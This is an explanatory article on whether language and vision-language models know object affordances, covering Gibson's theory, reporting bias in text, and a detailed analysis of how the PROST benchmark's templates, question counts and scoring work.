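# Affordance knowledge in language and vision-language models, and how PROST and other probes test it

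## What an affordance is, and what it would mean for a model to know one

An affordance is an action that an object or surface makes possible for a given agent. A chair affords sitting for an adult, and a drop of honey affords eating for an ant. The twentieth-century American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun for his theory of how animals see their surroundings. Artificial intelligence researchers now use it when they ask whether a model trained on text, or on text and pictures, has learned facts such as that boxes stack, balls roll and a dropped glass breaks. The question matters because some engineers want to use these models to choose actions for robots, which requires knowing that a drawer can be pulled open as well as what it is called. It also bears on an older argument about whether a person or machine can learn what words mean from other words alone.

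### Gibson's definition and the place of the agent

In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book, Gibson defined the affordances of the environment as "what it offers the animal, what it provides or furnishes", for good or ill. His first example is the ground, which supports an animal if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, and large and rigid enough. A physicist could measure each of these properties in standard units, but how large and rigid is enough depends on the animal. For example, the surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a person.

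A flat, rigid surface affords sitting if it is about knee-high to the person using it. An adult can sit on a rock ledge 45 centimetres above a path, but the same ledge comes up to about a toddler's waist, so the toddler cannot sit on it, though it may do for leaning or climbing. Whether the ledge affords sitting therefore depends on the person. Gibson treated grasping in the same way. A hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one, because the hand's span sets the limit.

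Psychologists still disagree about what sort of thing an affordance is. Chemero, who is a party to the dispute, describes two positions in his encyclopedia article *Affordances* (2024). Turvey and colleagues proposed in 1981 that affordances are dispositions of objects, like the fragility of an unbroken pane of glass, and that each one pairs with an ability of the animal. Most experimental work has followed this view. Chemero argued in 2003 that an affordance is a relation between an agent's abilities and features of its surroundings. The agent's abilities matter in both views, and experiments support this. In 1984 Warren asked people whether they could climb stairs of various heights, and their judgements were correct and varied with the length of their legs.

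Tests for computer models usually leave out the agent. *PROST* (Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues, 2021), a set of 18,736 multiple-choice questions that test language models on the physical world, uses fixed lists of objects that have or lack each affordance. For example, a glass is breakable and a pillow is not. Leaving out the agent matters little for breaking, since a glass is fragile whoever drops it, but a fixed label for whether a ledge can be sat on would be wrong for some people. Test builders accept this simplification because it gives every question one right answer, with a typical adult as the unstated agent.

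Gibson also objected to fixed classes because one object can have many uses. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or part of a wall, and a person can see these uses without settling what to call it. He held that people see affordances directly, without first registering an object's qualities and then working out its uses. Work on AI has taken a different approach. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines affordance reasoning as inferring an object's action possibilities from physical properties such as shape and material. Whether or not Gibson was right about human sight, his account cannot apply to a model that reads only text, because he located the information about affordances in the light that reaches the eye. Such a model can only have stored what people write about objects, or have learned to infer affordances from it.

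### Four things to know about a drinking glass

"The model knows that a glass can break" could mean at least four things.

1. *People say that glasses break.* The words "glass", "drop" and "shatter" keep company in books and on web pages. A model that has stored this link will connect "glass" with "break" whenever it meets the word. Answering in this way is recall.
2. *Thin, brittle things break.* A model that has this general fact can apply it to an object with no familiar name, such as a thin-walled ceramic tube from a laboratory. This is inference from properties.
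3. *This glass, on this carpet, may not break.* Here the details of one situation (a thick tumbler, a short fall, a soft floor) override what usually happens.
4. *What happens when the glass lands.* It may bounce once and roll under the table, or lose a chip from its rim, or burst and throw splinters across the room. Someone who knows this can describe the course of the event as well as its likely result.

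Either of these can exist without the other. A model could link "glass" to "break" without any of the rest, and a person who speaks no English may know what will happen to the tumbler. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues point out that children grab and push things and form concepts about them before they can talk, and attach the words later. A model trained on text starts with the words instead.

Most tests cover only one or two of the four. In one PROST question, someone drops a pen, a coin, a pillow and a glass from a balcony, and the model must pick the one most likely to break. A model can choose "glass" through recall or through the general fact that brittle things break easily, and its answer doesn't show which. The question doesn't include a carpet or cover what happens on landing. It is narrower than the paper's opening example, in which a reader hears that someone dropped a pint glass,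 pictures the scene and reasons about gravity and impact.

Jiang and colleagues argue that most affordance benchmarks name the object, which lets a model rely on memorised pairs of objects and uses. Their test hides the object, and the model must find out what it affords by asking yes/no questions about its physical properties. This removes the easiest way to answer from memory. A4Bench includes affordances that depend on context or on the individual, so it is closer to the example of the glass on the carpet.

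All of these tests use a model's output as evidence. *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models* (Farzulla, 2026) calls such outputs "affordance reports" and warns against confusing them with the affordances themselves. Given a photograph of a dining table and no special role, one model reported a flat surface for meals, work or socialising. When prompted to look as a security professional would, it reported the same table as a barrier. Either use may be sound, but the report alone doesn't show whether this table would block a doorway, and a model can also report a use for an object that is not in the picture.

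### How the models learn, and how researchers question them

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gives the example of a sentence that begins "I want a scoop of", which most people would continue with "ice cream" because they have seen those words together. Developers train the network by having it repeatedly guess missing words in an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers after each guess to make the right word more probable.

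A causal language model predicts each word from the words before it. Given "She dropped the glass and it", it learns to put a high probability on continuations such as "shattered". OpenAI's GPT models and today's chatbots work this way. A masked language model, such as Google's BERT from 2018, fills in a blank using the text on both sides, as in "She dropped the ___ and it shattered". Neither kind of training has a part devoted to physics, so if a model acquires facts about glass, it does so because they help it predict words.

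Strictly, the models predict tokens, the units in which they read and write. A common word is a single token, while a rare word is split into several. This limits which answers a test can use, because a masked model fills each blank with one token. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues therefore chose objects whose names are a single token for a wide range of models. "Egg" and "glass" qualify, but the name of a less common object might not.

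Developers train vision-language models on images paired with text, such as captioned photographs. Some of these models learn to score captions by how well they fit an image. Others convert the image into numbers that a language model processes along with the words, so they can answer questions about a picture. This training gives the models some grounding, a link between words and perception or action. Kennington considers this a step in the right direction but notes that images make up a small part of the physical experience from which people draw meaning. For example, a photograph of a tumbler on a shelf does not show its weight or the sound it would make if it fell on tiles.

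Training usually comes in stages. After the long first stage, developers can continue training the model on a smaller, chosen set of data, which they call fine-tuning. This can turn a general model into a translator, for instance, or teach it to answer a particular sort of exam question. It also makes it harder to find out what the model already knew, because a model fine-tuned on a thousand sample questions may have learned patterns in how the questions are written along with the subject, or instead of it.

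For this reason, researchers often use a probe, a test for one particular kind of knowledge, and run it zero-shot, with no training or worked examples for the task. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues released no training questions with PROST so that models could not succeed through accidental regularities shared by training and test questions. This also means that models get no practice with the form of the question. Psychologists commonly give people instructions and practice trials for that purpose, which makes some comparisons between people and models uneven.

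Probe scores are usually compared with chance, the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 20% with five. Chance is a weak standard if some answers are right much more often than others, because a model can then beat it by always giving the most common one. A careful study therefore also reports the score from always giving the same answer.

### Whether the knowledge is there, and whether a test would show it

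Two questions run through the whole literature on affordances in models, and authors do not always keep them apart.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues started from the hypothesis that a lack of real-world experience limits language models in understanding statements about the physical world and in reasoning about their implications. Kennington accepts that language models can learn affordances, mostly because people mention them in the training text, but he doubts that a model which has seen only text has any notion of what concrete words mean. These positions conflict less than they seem to. A text model can easily recall that glasses break because people write about it, but they write much less about how a particular glass behaves on a particular carpet, and they leave out a good deal that everyone takes for granted.

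A model could know an affordance and still fail a test of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) extends the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to models. Competence is an underlying capacity, and performance is its use on a particular occasion, under particular constraints. A child may fail a test of whether she can attribute a false belief to someone else only because the wording confuses her. Similarly, the prompt's format, the way text is split into tokens, or a limit on the form of the answer can lower a model's score. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) therefore proposes that failing a task is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having it.

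Hu and Lewis (2024) found such an explanation in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, where they re-examined a memory test in which the subject judges whether the current item matches the one two or three places earlier. Other researchers had interpreted GPT-3.5's falling scores as a sign of a working memory limit like that of humans. Hu and Lewis analysed open-source models that ranged from poor to good at the task and showed that poor scores came at least partly from models' failure to understand the task and keep to it.

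In *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge*, Sattigeri (2026) tested affordances directly. He showed eight vision-language models pictures of 19 objects with moving parts and asked them to choose, from five labels, the motion a robot should apply. "Push" was correct for eight of the objects, but the models chose it in only one of those 64 cases. Accuracy ranged from 0.158 to 0.474, so every model did worse than always answering "pull", which scores 0.526. Based on these results, the models appear to lack the idea of pushing altogether.

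Sattigeri then read the outputs and found that, for a camera, the models had explained how to pick it up, while his answer key was about its button. When he named the part in the prompt, accuracy rose for all eight models, to between 0.684 and 0.947, and the models chose "push" for seven or eight of the eight objects. Nineteen objects are too few to rank the models, but the improvement was large and consistent.

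High scores need the same suspicion. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) asks whether a model that passes a human test for an ability has that ability. It may not, since recall is enough to get the glass on the balcony right. A high score can also come from the way a test is built, as in the second task of Sattigeri's study. The models had to mark where to grasp a tool in each of 28 photographs, and an answer counted as a hit if it fell within 15% of the image's diagonal from the correct point. Four of the eight models hit every time, but always choosing the centre of the picture hit 92.9% of the time, because the tools sat near the middle of the frame. Only three models clearly beat that fixed answer on average distance from the correct point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, one of the four with perfect hit rates, was barely closer than the centre (0.0955 against 0.0968 of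 the image's scale).

The recovered scores on objects like the camera also need careful interpretation. Sattigeri assigned the correct action by type of part, with "push" for a button and "pull" for a drawer or a hinged door. A model that has only memorized that buttons are for pushing would do well once the prompt mentions the button. He acknowledges that a model can match his labels without any general account of mechanics. His experiment is good evidence that the models already had "push" available before the prompt mentioned the button. It would take a different test to find out whether any of them could tell how an unfamiliar part moves from its shape.

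## What text records about how objects behave

A model trained only on text has to learn about dropped glasses from what people write about them. Some researchers measure how much people write about the behavior of objects by building programs that extract facts about objects from large collections of text. Others compare these collections with the world to find what people leave out.

### How word prediction could teach that a glass breaks

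In books and web pages, the words "dropped the glass and it" often come before "shattered" or "broke", and seldom before "wilted". A model trained on many such sentences learns to give "shattered" a high probability after those words and a low one after "dropped the pillow and it". This association is enough for the model to recall that a dropped glass often breaks.

Verbs add to this, because most of them go with only some nouns. People shatter windows and vases, and they fold shirts and maps. Linguists call this selectional preference, and a program can use it by counting which verbs take a given noun as their object. Raw counts mislead, since people "see" and "have" nearly everything. Researchers therefore often compare each count with the one they would expect if verbs and nouns paired up at random:

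PPMI(noun, verb) = max(0, log [ P(noun, verb) / (P(noun) × P(verb)) ])

PPMI stands for positive pointwise mutual information. P(noun, verb) is the share of all verb-object pairs that consist of this verb and this noun, and P(noun) and P(verb) are the shares that contain each word. In an invented example, "shatter" is the verb in 1 of every 10,000 pairs overall, but in 1 of every 200 pairs whose noun is "vase". The ratio is 50, and its natural logarithm is about 3.9. If "see" is no more common with "vase" than with other nouns, the ratio is 1, the logarithm is 0, and the verb drops out.

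The same table lets a program generalise. A collection of text may never mention a carafe shattering, but it will mention people filling and rinsing carafes, as they do jugs and vases. A program that groups nouns by the verbs they share will then rank "shatter" higher among the verbs for "carafe". The same method can wrongly suggest that plastic buckets shatter, because people fill and rinse those too. A neural network that predicts words never writes out such a table, but its training encourages a similar generalisation, since treating "carafe" much like "jug" improves its predictions.

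*Understanding Mental Representations of Objects Through Verbs Applied to Them* (2021) extracted verb-object pairs from about three billion words of web pages and Wikipedia, covering 1,755 objects and about 2,500 verbs. It compressed a table of how strongly each verb was associated with each object (measured by PPMI) into 70 groups of verbs that tend to share objects, then used these groups to rank the verbs for each object. Researchers had separately asked people "What can you do with this object?" The verbs people named appeared, on average, 12% of the way down the ranking, compared with 50% for a random order and 23% for a ranking based on the uncompressed table.

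Grammar mattered more than the amount of text. Word vectors (lists of numbers that represent each word by the words that appear near it) ranked the same verbs 20% of the way down the list, although they were built from 280 times as much text. They count a verb that appears near a noun even if the verb doesn't apply to the noun.

### Programs that mine affordances from text

Chao, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Mining Semantic Affordances of Visual Object Categories*, collected one of the sets of human judgements that later work uses to check such rankings. They paired 957 actions with 20 kinds of object and asked five people whether each pair was possible, for example whether it is possible to hunt a car. People judged about a quarter of the pairs possible. Ranking actions by how often the verb and noun occur together in Google's collection of books scored 40.7 on a scale where a perfect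 ranking scores 100 and a random one 25.2.

Some of the program's errors came from relying on word counts. "Photograph an airplane" never occurs in the collection, so the program rated it impossible. It also made an error with "feed" and "bus", which often occur together, probably because of sentences about Twitter feeds on bus schedules. A method that ignored the book counts and copied the human answers for the most similar of the other objects did better, at 53.1, and a more elaborate method of filling in answers from other objects reached 63.7. Those methods start with human answers that a text model does not have, but their scores suggest that an object's affordances depend closely on what kind of thing it is.

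In *Unsupervised Inference of Object Affordance from Text Corpora*, Persiani and Hellström (2019) wanted to build a list of object uses for robots. They chose 142,627 how-to questions and their answers from Yahoo! Answers because they expected people asking for help with daily life to mention more useful actions than an encyclopedia does. Software marked the verb and its object in each sentence, so "Crack the egg" gave the pair egg and crack. The researchers kept pairs that occurred at least seven times and discarded words that did not name physical things or actions, which left 33,655 object names and 11,923 actions. They then trained a neural network on 734,002 pairs and tested it on 314,572 pairs whose objects were not in the training data.

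An answer counted as correct if the verb from the held-out pair was among the network's most probable verbs for that object. The best version scored 0.35. For "door" it produced "open", "pull", "shut", "put" and "get", and for "money" it produced "loan" and "inherit". The score measures agreement with other sentences from the same website. Nobody checked whether the unmatched verbs were wrong, so a network would lose credit for proposing a sensible use that those sentences didn't mention.

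One of their comparisons bears on the idea that what a model learns about one noun carries over to similar nouns. A simpler program found the known object whose word vector was closest to the new one and copied its verbs. It scored just above zero, worse than a program that ignored the object and always proposed the most common verbs. Copying verbs from a similar noun did work for Chao and colleagues, who measured similarity with WordNet, a dictionary that people had organized by kind of thing. Words that appear in similar contexts do not always name things with similar uses, so a model has to learn which similarities matter.

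In *Verb Physics*, Forbes and Choi (2017) studied the physical properties behind affordances. People rarely write that a house is bigger than a person, but they do write "Tyler entered his house", which implies that it is. Similarly, "x threw y" usually implies that x is larger and heavier than y, and that y is moving faster. Forbes and Choi collected 100 common action verbs in 813 sentence patterns, and 3,656 pairs of objects that occur in those patterns. Crowd workers compared the objects in each pair by size, weight, strength, rigidness and speed, and did the same for x and y in each pattern.

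Their program linked facts about pairs of objects to facts about verbs. If books described people throwing basketballs, the program tied the pair "person, basketball" to the pattern "x threw y" and pushed both towards the same answer. Given that a person is bigger than a basketball, it became more likely to infer that throwers are bigger than what they throw, and then that a person is bigger than a stone. The researchers supplied a few human answers, and the program inferred the rest.

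| Test | Random choice | Always the commonest answer | Word vectors alone | Full program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a verb pattern implies | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| How two objects compare | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The program started with 5% of the answers of the kind it had to predict and 20% of the other kind. With only 5% of both, it did no better than the word vectors, at 0.65 and 0.66, so its advantage came partly from the extra human answers. None of the five properties is an affordance. Strength, by which Forbes and Choi mean durability, is the most closely related to breaking, and the program compared objects' strength correctly 72% of the time. Ordinary sentences contain evidence about physical properties that no one states outright, though in 2017 extracting it took human help.

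### What people leave out

All these methods treat frequency in text as a guide to the world, and there is some support for this. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) cites a 2003 study by Keller and Lapata, who found a rank correlation of 0.6 between web counts and people's judgements of how plausible word pairs are. But that figure holds for frequent pairs, and many facts about objects do not appear often in writing.

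Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term "reporting bias" for the mismatch between how often text mentions things and how often they happen. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Americans had one motorcycle crash per 122,000 miles travelled and one plane crash per 80 million, yet the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. Gordon and Van Durme attribute this to people's preference for what is interesting and to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. They add that some facts may go unstated because people learn them before they can talk, such as the fact that nobody can walk through a wall or grab something out of reach.

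People rarely write that a glass is breakable, because everyone knows it, but they do report breakages. They usually don't mention a dropped glass that lands on carpet and survives, so this bias may lead a model to overestimate how often dropped glasses break.

Gordon and Van Durme also show that text can imply facts it doesn't state. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break, because "but" marks a contrast with what was expected. Similarly, "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them, and a mention of a ghost walking through walls implies that people can't. A program that counts statements misses these implications, while one that must predict the word after "but" can predict better by learning them.

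### Colour as a test case

It is hard to count how often people write about the outcome of a fall, because the evidence may be spread over several sentences. Mentions of colour are easier to count, because English has eleven basic colour words and they often stand directly before the noun. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021), by the same four researchers as PROST, uses colour to test whether reporting bias harms language models. It reports that "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana" in Google's book collection.

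Paik and colleagues asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects has each of eleven colours. They compared the answers with the book counts and with the predictions of 14 text-only models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT families. Writers mentioned a colour in 5.6% of references to objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, but in 20.3% of references to objects that can be any colour, such as cars, so they did leave out the colour more often when it was obvious. The models' predictions correlated at about 0.63 with the book counts and about 0.4 with human judgement. For objects with one typical colour, the best model named the right colour 42.9% of the time, while choosing the most common colour word in the books was right 43.9% of the time. Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone inherently limits understanding.

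That conclusion went too far, at least for colour. A year later, in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) put the same questions to much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, both long since superseded. After five worked examples, the largest GPT-3 was right for 82.3% of single-colour objects and the largest PaLM for 80.8%. Without examples, the figures were 71.2% and 53.0%, so part of the gain came from learning the form of the question. Across all 521 objects, PaLM's correlation with human judgement rose from 0.53 to 0.66 as the model grew from 8 to 540 billion parameters, while its correlation with the book counts fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60.

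Text evidently contains more information about colour than adjacent words show. Liu and colleagues offer two explanations, which they could not distinguish between. The large models may remember longer passages that state an object's colour. Or they may have gone beyond recall and learned that a word like "most" calls for the typical case, so that they complete "most bananas are" with "yellow" even though "green banana" is the more common phrase.

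### From colour to stacking and sliding

People rarely write that boxes stack or that books stay where they are put, because these facts are as obvious as the colour of a carrot. They mostly mention exceptions, such as a stackable chair or a non-slip mat. Counts of adjacent words will therefore mislead about how objects behave, as they do about the colour of bananas, and a small model's failure is weak evidence that a large one will fail.

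Affordances have one advantage over colour in text, because people write about what they do, such as stacking boxes. The verb-ranking study from 2021 supports this. Its verb groups were good predictors of whether people think of an object as an animal (a correlation of 0.84) or a tool (0.61), but poor predictors of how red it is (0.18). The advantage is smaller for sliding, rolling and bouncing, where the object is often the subject of the sentence, as in "the ball bounced". The study's program counted a noun only when someone did something to it. *Mental representations of objects reflect the ways in which we interact with them* (2020), a paper on the same approach, leaves nouns as subjects to future work.

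In other respects, colour is easier to learn. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, a study of the captions used to train vision-language models. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model can learn "black" once and reuse it. "Before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so learning one helps less with the other. Colour words are also common. "Black" alone occurs in 3.2% of captions in LAION, a collection of billions of images with text from the web. Kamath and colleagues searched LAION for spatial phrases such as "right of", checked samples by hand to exclude phrases like "right of way", and estimated that 0.1% of captions contain real spatial descriptions. Captions also rarely state obvious physical outcomes, such as that a thrown ball will fall.

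Stories and instruction manuals probably describe positions and consequences more often than these captions do. But sliding poses the difficulty that Kamath and colleagues describe, because it depends on both the object and the surface. A book slides on a polished table but stays put on a rubber mat. To learn this from text, a model needs sentences about many such pairs, or must infer it from what it has read about smooth and rubbery surfaces. *Text2Afford* (Adak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shows that even the noun can mislead, since an apple can roll but an apple logo cannot.

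### Whether text alone can be enough

The octopus in two of these titles comes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has built and asks for advice, the octopus, which has never seen a coconut or a rope, has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller distinguish the form of language, which is the marks themselves, from its meaning, which ties those marks to something outside language. They argue that a system trained on form alone has no way to learn meaning.

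In *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), Yonatan Bisk and colleagues make a related argument from an engineering perspective. They describe progressively wider sources of experience, from text collections to the whole web, perception, action in the world and interaction with other people, and argue that a system can learn only so much from text. Adak and colleagues apply this concern to affordances, since text alone doesn't give a reader the shape and texture a person would use to judge what an object can do.

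Text records how objects behave because the people who wrote it see and handle things, and their experience shaped which words they put together. Forbes and Choi describe their method as reverse engineering that shared knowledge from the consistent way people describe their interactions with the world. Research on people born blind also supports this view. In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people to order animals by size and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups largely agreed on everything except colour, although sighted people found colour the easiest to put into words. Kim and her colleagues infer that the blind participants seem to have reasoned from the kind of animal, for instance that a bat has the skin of a mammal and the shape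 of a bird, rather than simply memorising descriptions.

This is good evidence that language can carry knowledge of things a person has never perceived, but much weaker evidence that it can carry knowledge of how objects stack and slide. Someone born blind has lifted boxes, dropped cups and felt a plate slide across a table, and may draw on that experience, which a text-trained model lacks, when reasoning about an elephant.

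Bender and Koller's claim is about meaning, so a high test score alone cannot refute it. But their catapult example implies that a text-trained model should fail on new arrangements of even familiar objects, and that more text should not fix this. On the opposing view, the model should lack only knowledge that does not affect how people write, such as how far a cereal box slides on an oilcloth or which of two unlabelled jars feels heavier. It should cope with an unfamiliar object if a description mentions properties that matter, such as thin walls or a rounded base, because people have written a great deal about other things with those properties. The two views therefore differ most on objects and situations that nobody has described before. A question about dropping a glass cannot settle the disagreement, because many people have described that.

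## How PROST is built and scored

PROST's questions concern familiar events, such as dropping a glass, in wording that its designers hoped would be new to models. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues wrote 14 templates, short passages with gaps, and used a program to fill the gaps from lists of common objects. Each question has a context that describes a situation, a sentence with a blank, and four options, one of them correct.

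### Templates and objects

The templates cover ten concepts: direction, mass, height, circumference, and whether something is stackable, rollable, graspable, breakable, slideable or bounceable. The researchers picked these because they are clearly defined, easy for people to learn by interacting with the world, and usable by any agent with a body.

Direction has two templates. The first produces 12 questions in which a person walks north, east, south or west and then turns left, right or around, and the model must name the new direction. The second consists of four questions about a ball, and the model must choose whether the ball is moving towards the ground, the sky, the left or the right. The questions cover the moments just after someone drops it, just after someone throws it straight up, just after it reaches its highest point, and just after it bounces.

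Mass, height and circumference have two templates each, and the model must compare objects with a fixed ranking. For mass the ranking is leaf, coin, egg, apple, brick, microwave. For both height and circumference it is book, microwave, table, car, house, mountain. The questions test these properties through their effects. In one mass template, four objects moving at the same speed each hit a hockey puck, and the model must pick the puck that slides furthest. In the other, two objects sit on a seesaw, and it must pick the side that goes down. For height, it must pick the dropped ball that takes longest to fall or the staircase that is hardest to walk up. For circumference, it must pick the object that takes longest to walk around or the one that needs the most paint for a circle around it.

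Each affordance has one template and ten objects, five that have the affordance and five that lack it. For sliding and bouncing, the "objects" are surfaces or what covers them.

| Affordance | Situation | Have it | Lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stackable | Someone tries to stack four kinds of thing | books, blocks, boxes, coins, plates | balls, bottles, eggs, flowers, lamps |
| Rollable | Someone tries to roll four objects | apple, ball, bottle, egg, can | book, box, block, mirror, microwave |
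| Graspable | Someone moves four piles across a room with one hand | balls, blocks, books, bottles, flowers | flour, rice, salt, snow, sugar |
| Breakable | Someone drops four objects from a balcony | bottle, egg, glass, mirror, plate | ball, coin, pen, pillow, shirt |
| Slideable | Someone slides bricks across four surfaces | ice, frost, grease, oil, soap | carpet, concrete, grass, gravel, rubber |
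| Bounceable | Someone drops rubber balls onto four surfaces | asphalt, brick, concrete, rubber, steel | carpet, foam, grass, leaves, snow |

The table of templates in Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' paper contains a mistake, which also appears in the version published in the conference proceedings. The graspable row starts with the piles but continues with the question about breaking, and the breakable row has graspable objects as the options. The released data do not seem to have this mistake. Cory Paik, one of the four authors, put the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and the example question about breaking there has the right options. A separate collection of training exercises on Hugging Face reuses PROST questions, and its grasping questions are about which pile is the easiest or hardest to move. Anyone who rebuilt PROST from the printed table would get a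 different test from the released one.

### A breakable question and its inverse

To make a question about breaking, the program takes one object from the breakable list and three from the unbreakable list. In the example on Hugging Face, someone drops a glass, a pillow, a coin and a ball from a balcony. The model must complete "The ___ is the most likely to break". The options are the four objects, listed in the order the context names them, and the correct answer is "glass".

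PROST also has superlative inverses, in which "most" becomes "least". A question about which dropped object is most likely to break has one breakable object and three that should survive the fall, such as a pillow, a coin and a ball. With the same objects, the inverse would have three good answers, so the program uses one unbreakable object and three breakable ones instead. For example, if someone drops an egg, a pen, a glass and a bottle, the pen is least likely to break. Questions about mass, height and circumference don't need this change, because any four of the ordered objects include a largest and a smallest.

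The inverses test whether a model uses the whole question. A model that connects "break" with glasses and eggs but ignores "most" and "least" would get every ordinary question about breaking right and every inverse wrong. It would score 50% on these questions, compared with 100% if there were no inverses.

This check has two weaknesses for affordances. First, an ordinary question and its inverse have different sets of objects, so a gap between their scores mixes the effect of the superlative with the effect of the objects. For example, a model might do worse on the inverses because it rarely predicts the word "pen". Second, the correct answer is always the odd one out. In a question about piles of salt, books, blocks and balls, the salt differs from the rest in several ways, and a model could pick it without understanding that someone must carry the piles with one hand. Reversing the superlative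 doesn't expose this strategy, because the odd one out is still the right answer. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report no score for a program that picks the word least like the other three, which would show how well this strategy works.

### From 18,736 questions to 796

The program generates every possible ordering of the objects. For an affordance, there are 5 choices for the correct object, 60 ways to pick three of the other five objects and put them in order, 4 positions for the correct object, and 2 superlatives:

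5 × 60 × 4 × 2 = 2,400 questions per affordance

For mass, height and circumference, there are 360 ways to pick four of six objects and put them in order. With 2 superlatives, each template yields 720 questions, and each concept has two templates and so 1,440 questions. The total is

16 (direction) + 3 × 1,440 (mass, height, circumference) + 6 × 2,400 (affordances) = 18,736.

Most of these questions differ only in the order of the objects. Four objects have 24 possible orders, so the question about the glass, pillow, coin and ball appears 24 times. Ignoring order leaves 100 questions per affordance (5 correct objects × 10 sets of three others × 2 superlatives), or 600 in all, and 30 per attribute template, or 180 in all. The 16 direction questions stay as they are, so PROST has 796 distinct questions.

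The language varies even less. The Hugging Face copy has only 28 different sentences with blanks, and another copy on Hugging Face has 53 different words in each option column. Of these words, 51 name objects, surfaces or substances, and the other two come from the direction questions. Counting pairs like "ball" and "balls" as one, the whole test covers 42 kinds of thing.

PROST repeats each affordance question with the answer options in different orders, so the correct object appears equally often in each of the four positions. A model that always picks the last option therefore scores exactly 25%. With only one order per question, a model could score higher because it happened to pick the right position more often. Researchers can also measure position bias by comparing a model's scores when the correct object comes first, second, third or last.

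PROST's 18,736 questions give less statistical precision than the same number of independent questions would, because PROST repeats questions with the objects in different orders. The standard error of an accuracy p over n independent questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score near 25% on the 2,400 questions about breaking, the 95% margin is about ±1.7 percentage points if all the questions count as independent, and about ±8.5 points if they count as 100 questions, each asked in 24 orders. If a model picks the same object in all 24 orders, the wider margin is right because the extra orders add no information. If its answers change with the order, the right margin is somewhere between the two, but the score then partly reflects the order.

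Even ±8.5 points understates the uncertainty of a claim about breakable things in general, because the 100 questions share ten objects. Suppose a model classifies all ten correctly except that it treats mirrors as unbreakable. In 10 of the questions, the mirror is the right answer, so the model finds no breakable option and picks at random among four. In another 30, which are inverse questions, the mirror is one of the three breakable objects, so the model finds two unbreakable options instead of one and picks at random between them. It would score about 77.5%, losing 22.5 points because of one error about one object. A PROST score measures exactly how a model does on these questions, but it is a much rougher guide to how the model would do with ten other objects.

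The overall score depends even more on a few questions. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues give each of the ten concepts equal weight, so the 16 direction questions count as much as the 2,400 about breaking. They write that they average a concept's templates and count the four ball questions as one template. But that rule cannot produce a direction score of 46.7%, which several models received. Counting each ball question as a separate template can, and it also fits all the other published direction scores. Each ball question is then worth 20 points of the direction score and 2 points of the overall average, which is more than some of the differences between models.

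### How each kind of model answers

The models were trained on different text tasks, so they could not all be tested in the same way. Most received only the context and the sentence with the blank, without a lettered list of options, and the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the four words.

Causal models, here OpenAI's GPT and GPT-2, can't fill a blank in the middle of a sentence. The researchers therefore gave them four complete versions of each question, one with each option in the blank, and took the most probable version as the answer. The context is the same in all four, so the comparison comes down to

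score(option) = P(option | context, "The") × P("is the most likely to break" | context, "The", option).

In an invented example, a model gives "ball" a probability of 0.05 after "The" and "glass" 0.02, because "ball" is the more natural next word. It then gives "is the most likely to break" a probability of 0.0002 after "ball" and 0.001 after "glass". Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.00001 for "ball" and 0.00002 for "glass", so the answer is "glass". If "ball" comes last in the context and this raises its probability to 0.15, its product rises to 0.00003 and the answer becomes "ball", even though the continuation about breaking is still five times as likely after "glass". Causal models are also at a disadvantage with inverses because they predict the object before "most" or "least" appears, so the superlative can affect only the second probability.

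Masked models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) give every word in their vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. The researchers compared only the four options and took the most probable one as the model's answer. This helps the models, because a word outside the options can never count as their answer.

Google trained T5 to fill in missing stretches of text. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues gave it PROST's sentences with a marker in place of the blank and limited its answer to a single token. UnifiedQA is a version of T5 fine-tuned on eight question-answering datasets, including school exams and reading tests. For this model, they put PROST into the format it was trained on, with the question first, then four lettered options, then the context.

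UnifiedQA thus had two advantages: it had been trained to answer questions, and it could see the list of options. Its questions were also worded slightly differently. In the inverse of a bouncing question on Hugging Face, the balls land on asphalt, brick, rubber and leaves. The fill-in-the-blank version is about which ball "bounces the fewest times", while the multiple-choice version is "Which ball bounces the least?", where "least" could refer to height as well as number. Comparisons between UnifiedQA and the other models therefore reflect more than its additional training.

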